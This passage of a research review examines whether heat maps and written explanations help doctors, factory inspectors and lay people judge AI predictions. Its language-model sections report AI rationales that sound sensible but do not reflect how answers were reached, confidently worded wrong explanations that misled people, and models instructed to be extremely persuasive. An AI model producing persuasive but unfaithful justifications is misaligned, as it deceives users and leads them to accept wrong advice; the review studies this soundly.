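Other participants had to state their own choice first, and the explanation then compared it with the model's. They learned about as much and were about as accurate as participants whose choices the system predicted instead, but they felt less competent and less in control. Predicting people's choices therefore avoided some of the dislike that comes with making them answer first. Buçinca and colleagues measured learning only over the short term, so it is unknown whether the improvement in skill lasts.

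## Doctors and factory inspectors shown heat maps

Most participants in the experiments on apartments, mazes and meals were crowd workers, who had no special knowledge of the task and little to lose by getting it wrong. Explanations should be more useful to professionals checking individual predictions, because professionals have the knowledge that advocates of explanation want to combine with the model's. A doctor knows that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so a heat map that highlights a patient's spine should make the doctor doubt a prediction of pneumonia.

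### A pneumonia score that measured age

Regulatory guidance had recommended explanations as a way to limit the harm from models' errors, but nobody had shown that they work. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states.

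The clinicians read descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged three possible causes separately: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw two patients without a model, then six with one. Three of the six came with predictions from a standard model, and the other three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The Hospitalist reports that the clinicians then saw a last patient with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions, and the other 231 saw the predictions alone.

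One biased model had learned to estimate age from the X-ray, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The researchers presented its output as the likelihood of pneumonia, which was high for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The standard model's map for a patient who did have pneumonia highlighted the relevant part of the lung. Another model classified overweight patients as having heart failure, and its maps highlighted body fat, a co-author told Axios for *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

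Without a model, clinicians got 73.0% of the diagnoses right. The table shows how far the models moved them from that baseline:

| Advice | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

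A loss of 11.3 points means that each clinician made, on average, about one extra mistake in the nine diagnoses they made with a biased model. Heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of that loss, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The extra mistakes were mainly diagnoses of diseases that the patients did not have, which lowered specificity, the share of patients without a condition whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it.

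The results don't show that heat maps help when the model is sound but fail when it is biased. The 4.4 points are the combined effect of the standard model and its heat map. The heat map added only 1.5 points to the standard model's benefit, and if the estimates with and without it were independent, the interval for that difference would run from about −2 to 5. The estimated benefit of a heat map was larger with the biased models. Both estimates of the heat map's benefit are compatible with no benefit and with a modest one. The experiment does rule out full protection against the biased models, since even at the top of the interval for those models, heat maps would have recovered only 7.2 of the 11.3 points.

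The averages also give a rough idea of how much bias a hospital could tolerate. If the model is biased for a share p of the hospital's patients, predictions without heat maps would change accuracy by 2.9·(1 − p) − 11.3·p, which is positive only when p is below about 20%. With heat maps the limit would be about 33%, but the difference between the two limits depends on effects that could be due to chance.

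### Why the maps gave no warning

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the biased models focused entirely on areas unrelated to the disease, and that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the predictions.

One possible reason they didn't is that nearly 67% of the participants, according to Healthcare Dive, were unaware that a model could be systematically biased. People who don't know about such bias have no reason to look for signs of it. This could account for the whole result. If heat maps had restored full accuracy to the third who knew about bias and done nothing for the rest, the average gain would have been about 3.7 points, well within the interval.

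Some evidence goes against such a simple account. In Adebayo and colleagues' study of dog classifiers, a warning about spurious signals did not change the median ratings from participants who had heat maps. But those participants were judging a whole model, and many had trained one themselves.

The flaw was also harder to spot in the maps than it seems to someone who already knows about it. A clinician who sees a highlighted spine has to work out that the model relied on bone density, that low bone density indicates age, and that the model was using age in place of signs of pneumonia. Even then, a doctor might not object, because pneumonia is more common in old people. The case description already gave the patient's age, so a score based only on age added no information, but the heat map doesn't show that the score was based only on age.

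A clinician may also have learned to ignore strange maps. The most commonly used method for making them is poor at locating disease on chest X-rays, so a map can highlight areas outside the lungs even when the prediction is sound. The false alarms in Adebayo and colleagues' study were of the same kind. Someone who dismisses odd highlights as noise will usually be right, but will miss the occasional one that matters.

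Jabbour and colleagues suggested that clinicians may need more training with explanations, and that text might work better than images. They also noted that they had surveyed the people who make treatment decisions, and that other clinicians, such as radiologists, who look at X-rays every day, might understand the maps better. The participants had a median age of 34, younger than average for the profession, and answered a web survey with no real patient at risk.

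### Removing the wrong predictions

If doctors can't tell which predictions to ignore, a program could hide the doubtful ones. The same team tested this with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025). The clinicians again assessed patients with acute respiratory failure, and this time also chose treatments. In place of some predictions, one group saw only the message "the model defers to you".

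The program had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions it would hide. It hid every wrong prediction. The researchers also made it hide some correct ones, about 11% of the hidden predictions, so that it would not be perfect.

For the conditions that the program singled out, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without a model and 50% of the time when they saw the model's bad advice. Hiding the advice recovered part of the loss, but clinicians then failed to treat significantly more patients who needed treatment, especially if they had never used AI in their work. They may have taken the missing advice as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that the hidden prediction could be either positive or negative. In acute respiratory failure, a missed treatment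 may be more harmful than an unnecessary one.

None of these clinicians saw heat maps, but the result is relevant to what a heat map can achieve. A doctor who sees a suspicious map can at best disregard the prediction and start again. In this experiment, clinicians never saw the bad predictions, and they still made different decisions from clinicians working without a model.

### Explanations that make doctors accept advice

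An explanation can also raise accuracy by persuading doctors to accept good advice. An American experiment with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, compared two ways of explaining advice on chest X-rays: drawing a box around the region that supposedly led to the diagnosis, or showing a typical X-ray of the suggested condition beside the patient's own. Radiologists made both kinds of explanation by hand to imitate an accurate system. Each physician saw eight cases, six with correct advice and two with wrong advice.

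| | Box around the region | Typical X-ray for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnosis when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on the advice | about 19 seconds | about 23 seconds |

If the advice is right three times out of four, these rates give a joint accuracy of 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with typical X-rays. When the advice was right, two of the eight cases accounted for about 60% of the boxes' advantage. One was a hiatus hernia. The other was a rib fracture, which physicians diagnosed correctly 64% of the time with a box and 46% with a typical X-ray. Because a fracture is easy to overlook among two dozen ribs, a box around it makes it much easier to recognise.

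But physicians also accepted advice faster when it came with a box, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers called this reliance without verification. Wrong advice with a box did not do significantly more harm than wrong advice with a typical X-ray, but each physician saw only two such cases, so a difference could easily have gone undetected. The experiment also had no group that saw predictions without explanations, so it can show which explanation was better but not whether either was better than none.

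Susanne Gaube and colleagues had earlier compared annotated X-ray advice with plain advice. They suggested that doctors who are not imaging specialists, such as those in emergency medicine, may benefit most from such software, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. That finding concerns correct advice, and when advice is always right, joint accuracy is the rate at which people agree with it. The best explanation is then whichever one makes people accept everything. An experiment of this kind can show that annotations persuade people, but not whether they help people verify the advice.

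A later trial included wrong advice. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 doctors and trainees from ten countries to look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head scans. Everyone read each scan in three separate sessions, once without advice, once with a prediction, and once with both a prediction and annotations on the scan. Annotations made readers less likely to reject correct advice and improved performance, particularly on the harder scans that showed bleeding.

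The same trial evidently appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. A summary of that paper, Yesil (2026), *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that 50 of the readers were radiologists and that the advice was right in 80% of cases. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28). A reader who gets 80% of scans right alone would get about 88% right with such advice. This effect is large, but it compares correct, annotated advice with no advice, so it combines the effects of the annotations and the prediction. It also leaves out the 20% of cases where the advice was wrong.

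The trial's main conclusion is that rejecting correct advice did more harm than accepting wrong advice. *Calibrating Reliance*, which covers more than 300 medical professionals and six kinds of diagnosis, also found disuse of the advice to be the bigger problem. This is partly because correct advice was more common. In the brain-scan trial, 40 of the 50 scans came with correct advice and ten with wrong advice. A reader who rejected correct advice on five scans and accepted wrong advice on four would make more mistakes through underreliance than overreliance. Yet that reader would mishandle 12.5% of the scans with correct advice and 40% of those with wrong advice. In a hospital whose model was wrong more often, the same reader could make more mistakes through overreliance.

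Readers were 1.8 seconds faster with correct, annotated advice than without any, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) also examines time, in this case among ophthalmologists, who have to fit explanations into both diagnosis and the choice of treatment.

Studies of skin cancer diagnosis separate the effect of explanations from that of predictions more clearly, and their results are mixed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, a model's predictions raised clinicians' balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, and adding explanations produced no significant further gain. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on diseased cases and accuracy on healthy ones. A later experiment with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like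 explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found a gain from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations. With explanations, 34 of the dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

### Circuit boards and lung lesions

The strongest evidence for heat maps comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In two experiments, professionals did tasks from their own line of work with either a model's score alone or the same score and a heat map.

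In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. The workers averaged almost 14 years of experience. Beside each board they saw a photograph of a faultless one, as they do in their normal work, and a quality score from 0 to 100. The heat map showed where the board differed from a faultless one. In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lesion.

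| | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct predictions | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled wrong predictions | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

The factory result is the clearest success for heat maps in any of these experiments. Workers who saw heat maps accepted more of the model's correct predictions and caught more of its wrong ones than workers who saw only its score. They took no longer, about five seconds per board, and their balanced accuracy was 7.7 points higher (95% interval roughly 3 to 12). The model alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Workers with heat maps did slightly better than that on average, and 73.1% of them beat it, while workers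 who saw only the score did worse on average.

Almost all of the gain from heat maps came from workers accepting more of the model's correct predictions. The model found 26 of the 28 defects, and its balanced accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged three sound boards, so it made five mistakes on 200 boards and was 97.5% accurate. Applying the joint-accuracy formula to the rates in the table gives 93.3% for workers with the score alone and 98.6% for those with heat maps, a difference of about ten boards per worker. Catching more of the model's mistakes contributed about half a board, because there were only five to catch.

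The heat map probably helped because a low score indicates a defect but not where it is on the board. A worker with ten seconds may fail to find it and approve the board. With the score alone, workers missed about five of the 28 defects, more than the model did.

Senoner and colleagues told participants that the model could make mistakes, but not how rarely it did. In Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, one sentence about the model's accuracy helped slightly more than a heat map. Telling the factory workers that the model was right on 195 boards out of 200 might also have produced much of their extra agreement with it. That would not have shown them which five predictions to reject, but the finding that heat maps helped with those is less secure than the rest of the result because there were so few.

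### Radiologists accepted more of everything

Senoner and colleagues conclude that experts with heat maps are more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. However, only the factory workers overruled more of the wrong predictions when they had heat maps. Radiologists overruled fewer, 50.8% with heat maps compared with 57.7% without.

With heat maps, factory workers accepted correct predictions more often, by 5.1 percentage points, and wrong ones less often, by 10.5 points. Radiologists accepted both more often, by 9.7 points for correct predictions and 6.9 points for wrong ones, so they had become only slightly better at telling when the model was right.

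This still helped the radiologists, because the model was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays. The formula gives a joint accuracy of 70.9% with the score alone and 79.0% with heat maps. Radiologists found the same share of lesions with or without heat maps, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms.

The model alone was right on 90% of the X-rays, 11 points more than radiologists with heat maps, but the radiologists had slightly higher balanced accuracy, 83.8% to 82.2%. The model found five of the seven lesions and raised three false alarms, while an average radiologist with a heat map found 6.3 lesions and raised almost ten false alarms. Balanced accuracy counts an X-ray with a lesion about six times as heavily as one without, so the additional 1.3 lesions outweigh the additional seven false alarms. Most doctors would probably agree, since a false alarm leads to another scan and a missed lesion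 may be cancer. But lesions were much more common in the experiment than in ordinary practice, where radiologists would raise many more false alarms for each lesion they found.

### What the factory had that the hospital lacked

When a heat map highlights a spot on a circuit board, a factory worker can check the same spot on a faultless board to see whether a component is missing. This comes close to letting the worker verify the model's answer. A radiologist has no such reference for a highlighted shadow on an X-ray, because chests vary from person to person.

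Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory experiment with crowd workers, and the results support this account. The crowd workers' balanced accuracy rose by 6.3 points with heat maps, nearly as much as the professionals'. They should have gained much less if the benefit came from combining the model's reasons with years of experience, rather than from comparing two photographs, which takes little training.

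The effect of a heat map also depends on the model's accuracy. When the model is right 97.5% of the time, a one-point drop in how often people accept its correct answers lowers joint accuracy 39 times as much as a one-point drop in how often they correct its mistakes, so a heat map that only increased trust would raise joint accuracy. In the brain-scan trial, where the model was 80% accurate, the ratio is 4. Where a biased model is usually wrong, more trust lowers joint accuracy. An explanation that only makes people more trusting could therefore look like a success in one study and a failure in another.

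Senoner and colleagues mention an earlier experiment, evidently Jabbour and colleagues', in which heat maps added only 1.5 points. They suggest that seeing biased explanations may have lowered participants' trust in the AI. That is possible, but the clinicians would have had to notice something wrong with the biased maps, and their diagnoses show little sign that they did.

The two experiments also tested different kinds of mistake. The circuit-board model made a few isolated errors, which Senoner and colleagues say can come from dust or a change in the light. Jabbour and colleagues' pneumonia model had learned to rely on the wrong thing. To test whether factory workers would notice that kind of mistake, researchers would have to give them a model that had learned a shortcut, such as treating a scratch on the tray under a board as a sign of a defect, and count how many sound boards the workers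 rejected because of it.

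## Written explanations from language models in skin diagnosis, radiology and reasoning tests

Unlike a heat map, a written rationale gives a reason in a sentence, such as "the mole has an irregular border". This is easy to follow and sounds like something a doctor would say.

A heat map is calculated from the model whose prediction it explains, but a language model can write reasons for any answer, including one that a different program produced. Suppose the fruit packer's Model A calls an apple bruised because it lies on a blue tray. A language model given the photograph and the answer "bruised" will probably describe a dark patch on the skin, because that is how bruises look. The packer would read a sensible reason without learning that the tray led to the answer.

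*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) uses "explanation" broadly, to mean details that support an answer, whether or not they describe how the model reached it. Explanations of this kind are a poor way to find a model's shortcuts. They could still help people check single cases, because a reader can compare each stated reason with the photograph or the text.

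### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues tested second-hand rationales of this kind in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025). The study was published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, and DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports main figures for the published version that match those in the preprint.

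In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training looked at photographs of moles and decided whether each was a melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. Everyone judged 12 photographs, once with advice and once without. The advice came from an image classifier that was right about ten of the 12. Participants saw its prediction and confidence, either alone or with one of three additions: a heat map, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a rationale for the prediction written by GPT-4V, a separate language model that accepts images.

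| Support | Change in accuracy when the prediction was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The kinds of support that raised accuracy more when the classifier was right also lowered it more when the classifier was wrong. People had only two possible answers, so these changes in accuracy mean that rationales made them choose the classifier's answer more often, whether it was right or wrong.

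Wrong advice lowered accuracy more than right advice raised it, partly because more people would have disagreed with the wrong advice to begin with. Participants working alone were 69.7% accurate. If they were equally accurate whether the model was right or wrong, about 30% of them would have disagreed with a right prediction and about 70% with a wrong one. On that assumption, right advice with a rationale persuaded a net 44% of the people who would have disagreed with it, and wrong advice with a rationale persuaded 30%. With only the prediction and confidence, the figures are 28% and 21%. People could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but the rationales mostly made all advice more persuasive.

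Compared with the prediction and confidence alone, a rationale raised people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the classifier was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 when the classifier was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate classifier, rationales would raise overall accuracy as long as it was right more than about 58% of the time. But this calculation ignores the uncertainty in those averages, and Xu and colleagues found no significant differences in overall accuracy between the four kinds of support. The evidence that rationales do extra harm is also weak, because each person saw only two wrong predictions and the estimated extra loss in the researchers' statistical model is 4.8 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 9.3.

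With advice of any kind, participants averaged 75.8%. They would have scored 83.3% by copying the classifier.

Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the prediction was right, participants did about 12 points better with poor rationales than with poor heat maps, which suggests that the quality of the reasons mattered little. Errors in the rationales were also hard to catch. In one case, the classifier mistook an atypical but benign mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves did not match in shape. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, but atypical moles can have it too, so a participant who checked the reason against the photograph could easily have found it confirmed. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so rationales written under different instructions might be less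 misleading.

### Whether physicians resisted bad advice

In the second experiment, which had a much harder task, 153 primary care physicians entered up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin diseases. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions, such as Lyme disease. The classifier was correct about 79% of the time. Without advice, the physicians put the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases. Advice raised this to about 33%.

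The four kinds of support ranked in the reverse of the order that lay people's results would suggest. Physicians gained most from the prediction and confidence alone (25.8 points) and least from the rationale (17.7 points), but the interval for the rationale's effect relative to the prediction and confidence alone includes zero (−20.7 to 4.4 points). Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports Xu's interpretation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the advice against their training, whereas non-experts use the same explanation to form an opinion.

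That may be true, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it. Physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. They could also have followed wrong advice without lowering their accuracy, by replacing one wrong diagnosis with another. Lay people had only two answers to choose from, so their accuracy fell every time wrong advice changed their answer.

The physicians also resisted much of the classifier's good advice. If the classifier was right in 79% of cases and physicians put the right diagnosis first in 33%, they put its correct suggestions first at most 42% of the time. The share of cases with the right diagnosis anywhere among their three rose from 16% to about 60%, so many physicians seem to have listed the suggestion second or third. Physicians who rank most advice below their own opinion will avoid some wrong suggestions without recognising that they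 are wrong.

Xu and colleagues tested expertise better by giving physicians and 320 medical students the same task. The students relied on the classifier more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. The study also counted "deferential" participants, who answered correctly only when the classifier was right. Deference was more common among students and among people who knew less about skin disease. However, this measure does not separate trust from lack of skill. A physician who ignored the advice and was right 11.5% of the time would misdiagnose both of two cases with wrong advice 78% of the time, and could then count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people did worse without advice.

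Participants in both experiments saw the advice either before or after making their own diagnosis. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* stresses that people, even physicians, deferred more when the advice came first. Among physicians with rationales, the share who deferred was 19 percentage points higher. But the experiment split 153 physicians among eight combinations of support and order, or about 19 in each, so the difference amounts to three or four people. Final accuracy was about the same in either order for both physicians and lay people.

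Rationales seemed to help physicians better judge when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with rationales and 0.08 without advice. This could be useful because a doctor who is unsure can order a biopsy or refer the patient to a specialist.

Explanations can help even experts. The dermatologists in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* benefited from them, although they know far more about skin than primary care physicians do.

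### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

In another experiment with doctors, the same language model made the diagnosis and wrote the reasons. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. A control group worked without the language model, GPT-4. The other groups saw one of three kinds of output:

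- a plain answer, with at most a very brief reason;
- a differential diagnosis, which lists five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood with a short justification for each;
- step-by-step reasoning that leads to a single diagnosis.

| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group (95% interval) | Followed a right diagnosis with sound reasons | Followed a wrong diagnosis with wrong reasons |
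|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% for the first answer, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain answer (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). But the two groups followed wrong diagnoses equally often (last column of the table), which doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's mistakes. Radiologists also followed right diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the reasoning was wrong, slightly more often than when it was sound. They seem to have paid more attention to the diagnosis than to whether the reasoning was sound.

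Much of the benefit may instead come from the model's diagnoses being better. Language models often give different answers when they reason step by step, and GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right this way than with the plain answer. If radiologists follow a correct diagnosis 90% of the time, that extra case could raise their accuracy by up to 4.5 points, more than half of the 7.2-point benefit.

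Spitzer and colleagues checked in two ways whether step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists apart from any difference in GPT-4's accuracy, and the results differed. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and reasons were right, step-by-step reasoning still multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 1.7 compared with the plain answer. When they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the plain answer, and the benefit was no longer statistically significant. The researchers object that the second check removes the cases where the advice mattered most. That objection is fair, but it is also hardest to separate the effects of better diagnoses and better explanations in those cases.

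The lists of five diagnoses went badly wrong in a different way. When the first suggestion was wrong, radiologists usually followed it. In one case, a 59-year-old woman had a tumour in an eye that had been blind for years, and cancer in her liver and spine. GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning reached the right diagnosis, melanoma of the eye, but its list put "metastatic carcinoma" first and left out melanoma. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. However, the wrong diagnoses differed between formats, and some may have been more believable than others, such as metastatic carcinoma for a patient whose cancer had spread.

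GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists, so this experiment did not produce complementary performance.

### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

People can check a written argument most easily when the problem is also in words. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on two tasks that differ in this respect. The participants were science and engineering students, who earned 10 shekels (about $3) for each right answer.

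The first task used visual matrices, which are three-by-three grids of shapes with one panel missing that the student picks from eight options. In a preliminary experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing a model's answer, and after also seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer and stayed level, at 48.8%, with the explanation. Their confidence rose after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

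In the main experiments, each group of 20 students saw a different kind of support. Each student answered ten hard questions, which the researchers chose so that the model was right on six and wrong on four.

| Task and support | Accuracy | Agreement rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices, no model | 24.6% | – | – |
| Matrices, prediction only | 53.5% | – | – |
| Matrices, heat map | 55.0% | – | – |
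| Matrices, written rationale | 57.0% | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Matrices, probability of each option | 60.5% | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Law school, prediction only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Law school, probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Law school, expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Law school, written rationale | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

On the matrix puzzles, students who saw the model's rationales corrected fewer than half as many of its mistakes as students who saw its probabilities. The phrase "persuasion paradox" is based on this result, which narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.055). The probabilities may have helped students find the right answer, as well as showing them when the model was unsure. Students who saw them solved 37.5% of the puzzles that the model got wrong, while students without a model solved only 24.6% of all the puzzles. If the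 right answer often had the second-highest probability, students could have used the probabilities to decide which answer to consider next.

The law-school questions came from the same admission test that Bansal and colleagues had used when they found no benefit from explanations. This time rationales raised accuracy by 24 points over the prediction alone, and the joint-accuracy formula confirms the figures:

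0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 72.5%

0.6 × 62.5% + 0.4 × 27.5% = 48.5%.

About 16 of the 24 points came from accepting more of the model's right answers and 8 from correcting more of its wrong ones. Unlike the lay people in the skin experiment, these students did not just trust the model more. They scored 12.5 points above the model's 60%, and people rarely outscore the model in experiments with explanations.

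A likely reason is that the reader can compare a written argument with the text of the question and notice where a step doesn't follow. A student using a written rationale for a matrix has to translate the words back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues favour a similar account but say that their experiments can't confirm it, because the two tasks also differed in the model, the quality of the rationales and the usefulness of the probabilities. In the law-school task, the probabilities were a poor guide because the model often gave very high ones to wrong answers.

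The size of the gain still needs confirmation. Each group had 20 students, who each saw four wrong predictions, so the rise in recovery from 27.5% to 47.5% is a rise from 22 to 38 correct answers out of 80. Those answers were all to the same four questions, and another four could give a different result. No group answered the law-school questions without a model, so the experiment can't show that students with rationales did better than they would have done alone. The experts' explanations raised accuracy by only 7 points, closer to the earlier result, and nobody knows why the language model's rationales worked so much better.

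Cohen and colleagues have since dropped the title *The Persuasion Paradox*, whose subtitle was about explanations that fail to improve team performance. They now conclude that no single kind of support is best for every task, which fits the law-school result much better.

### More persuasive reasons

The pattern in the mole experiment had appeared three years earlier, with a much weaker language model. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowd workers, in five groups of 16, to judge whether claims about topics such as the moons of Neptune were true. One group read explanations by ChatGPT, whose verdicts were right 78% of the time, and another read passages from Wikipedia.

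| | Claim only | ChatGPT's explanation | Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all claims | 59% | 74% | 73% |
| Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | 61% | 87% | 79% |
| Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | 49% | 35% | 54% |
| Minutes per claim | – | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The explanations saved a minute and a half per claim without lowering average accuracy, but they misled people when ChatGPT was wrong. Since no group saw ChatGPT's verdict without its reasons, the experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from the reasons. Wrong answers can do a lot of harm by themselves. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), access to mostly wrong AI advice on film trivia cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

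Si and colleagues also had ChatGPT argue both for and against each claim. People then believed fewer of its mistakes, but they were no more accurate overall than people who read the Wikipedia passages.

If rationales work mainly by persuasion, making them more persuasive should increase acceptance without improving judgement. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Their 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone had a high income. Some saw only a prediction from the language model GPT-4o. Others also saw a rationale that the researchers had told it to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. Participants learned the right answer after every decision.

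None of the rationales changed accuracy significantly. People followed the predictions more often with neutral rationales than with none, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. With extremely persuasive rationales, acceptance tapered off and decisions took longer, perhaps because people noticed the exaggerated language and became suspicious.

Accepting more of GPT-4o's answers had little effect on people's accuracy, partly because only about 70% of those answers were right. At that rate, accepting answers five percentage points more often, whether or not they are right, raises accuracy by only 2 points, which is too small a gain for an experiment of this size to detect reliably.

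### Sources and contradictions as warnings

An explanation could also include cues that help people notice when the answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT and saw that they looked for sources and lost trust when the answers contradicted themselves. They then tested the effects of sources and contradictions on 308 people, who answered factual questions with the help of a fictional assistant called Theta. Theta was wrong half the time, and participants received no feedback. To produce the explanations, the researchers told ChatGPT which answer to give, right or wrong, and asked it to explain why that answer was correct.

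| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. When Theta gave no sources, participants rated how well it justified its answer about the same whether the answer was right (5.52 out of 7) or wrong (5.51). With links to sources, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, though they clicked on a link only about a quarter of the time. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which users of actual chatbots can't count on.

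The questions were deliberately difficult. In a pilot study, fewer than half of the people answered each one correctly, so participants' own beliefs were often wrong. This explains why they accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw only Theta's answer. These acceptance rates are therefore a poor guide to how people would respond to easier questions.

People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. In one explanation, ChatGPT argued that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. The evidence is limited because only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers found these rather than planting them. Readers also need no special knowledge to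 see that 213 is less than two thirds of 430, whereas spotting the mistake in the mole experiment took medical training.

Agreement between sources may make people trust a model's answer too much. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged the prices of used cars with help from a model that combined a photograph with the car's specifications. Some participants also saw what the model concluded from each source separately. When the two conclusions agreed, these participants followed the model more, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the model was right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed. When the conclusions conflicted, seeing the conflict had no effect. Agreement between two sources is often a good sign outside the experiment, so the participants were applying a reasonable rule where it didn't work. Written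 explanations separately raised accuracy because people accepted more correct advice, but people did not get better at detecting errors.

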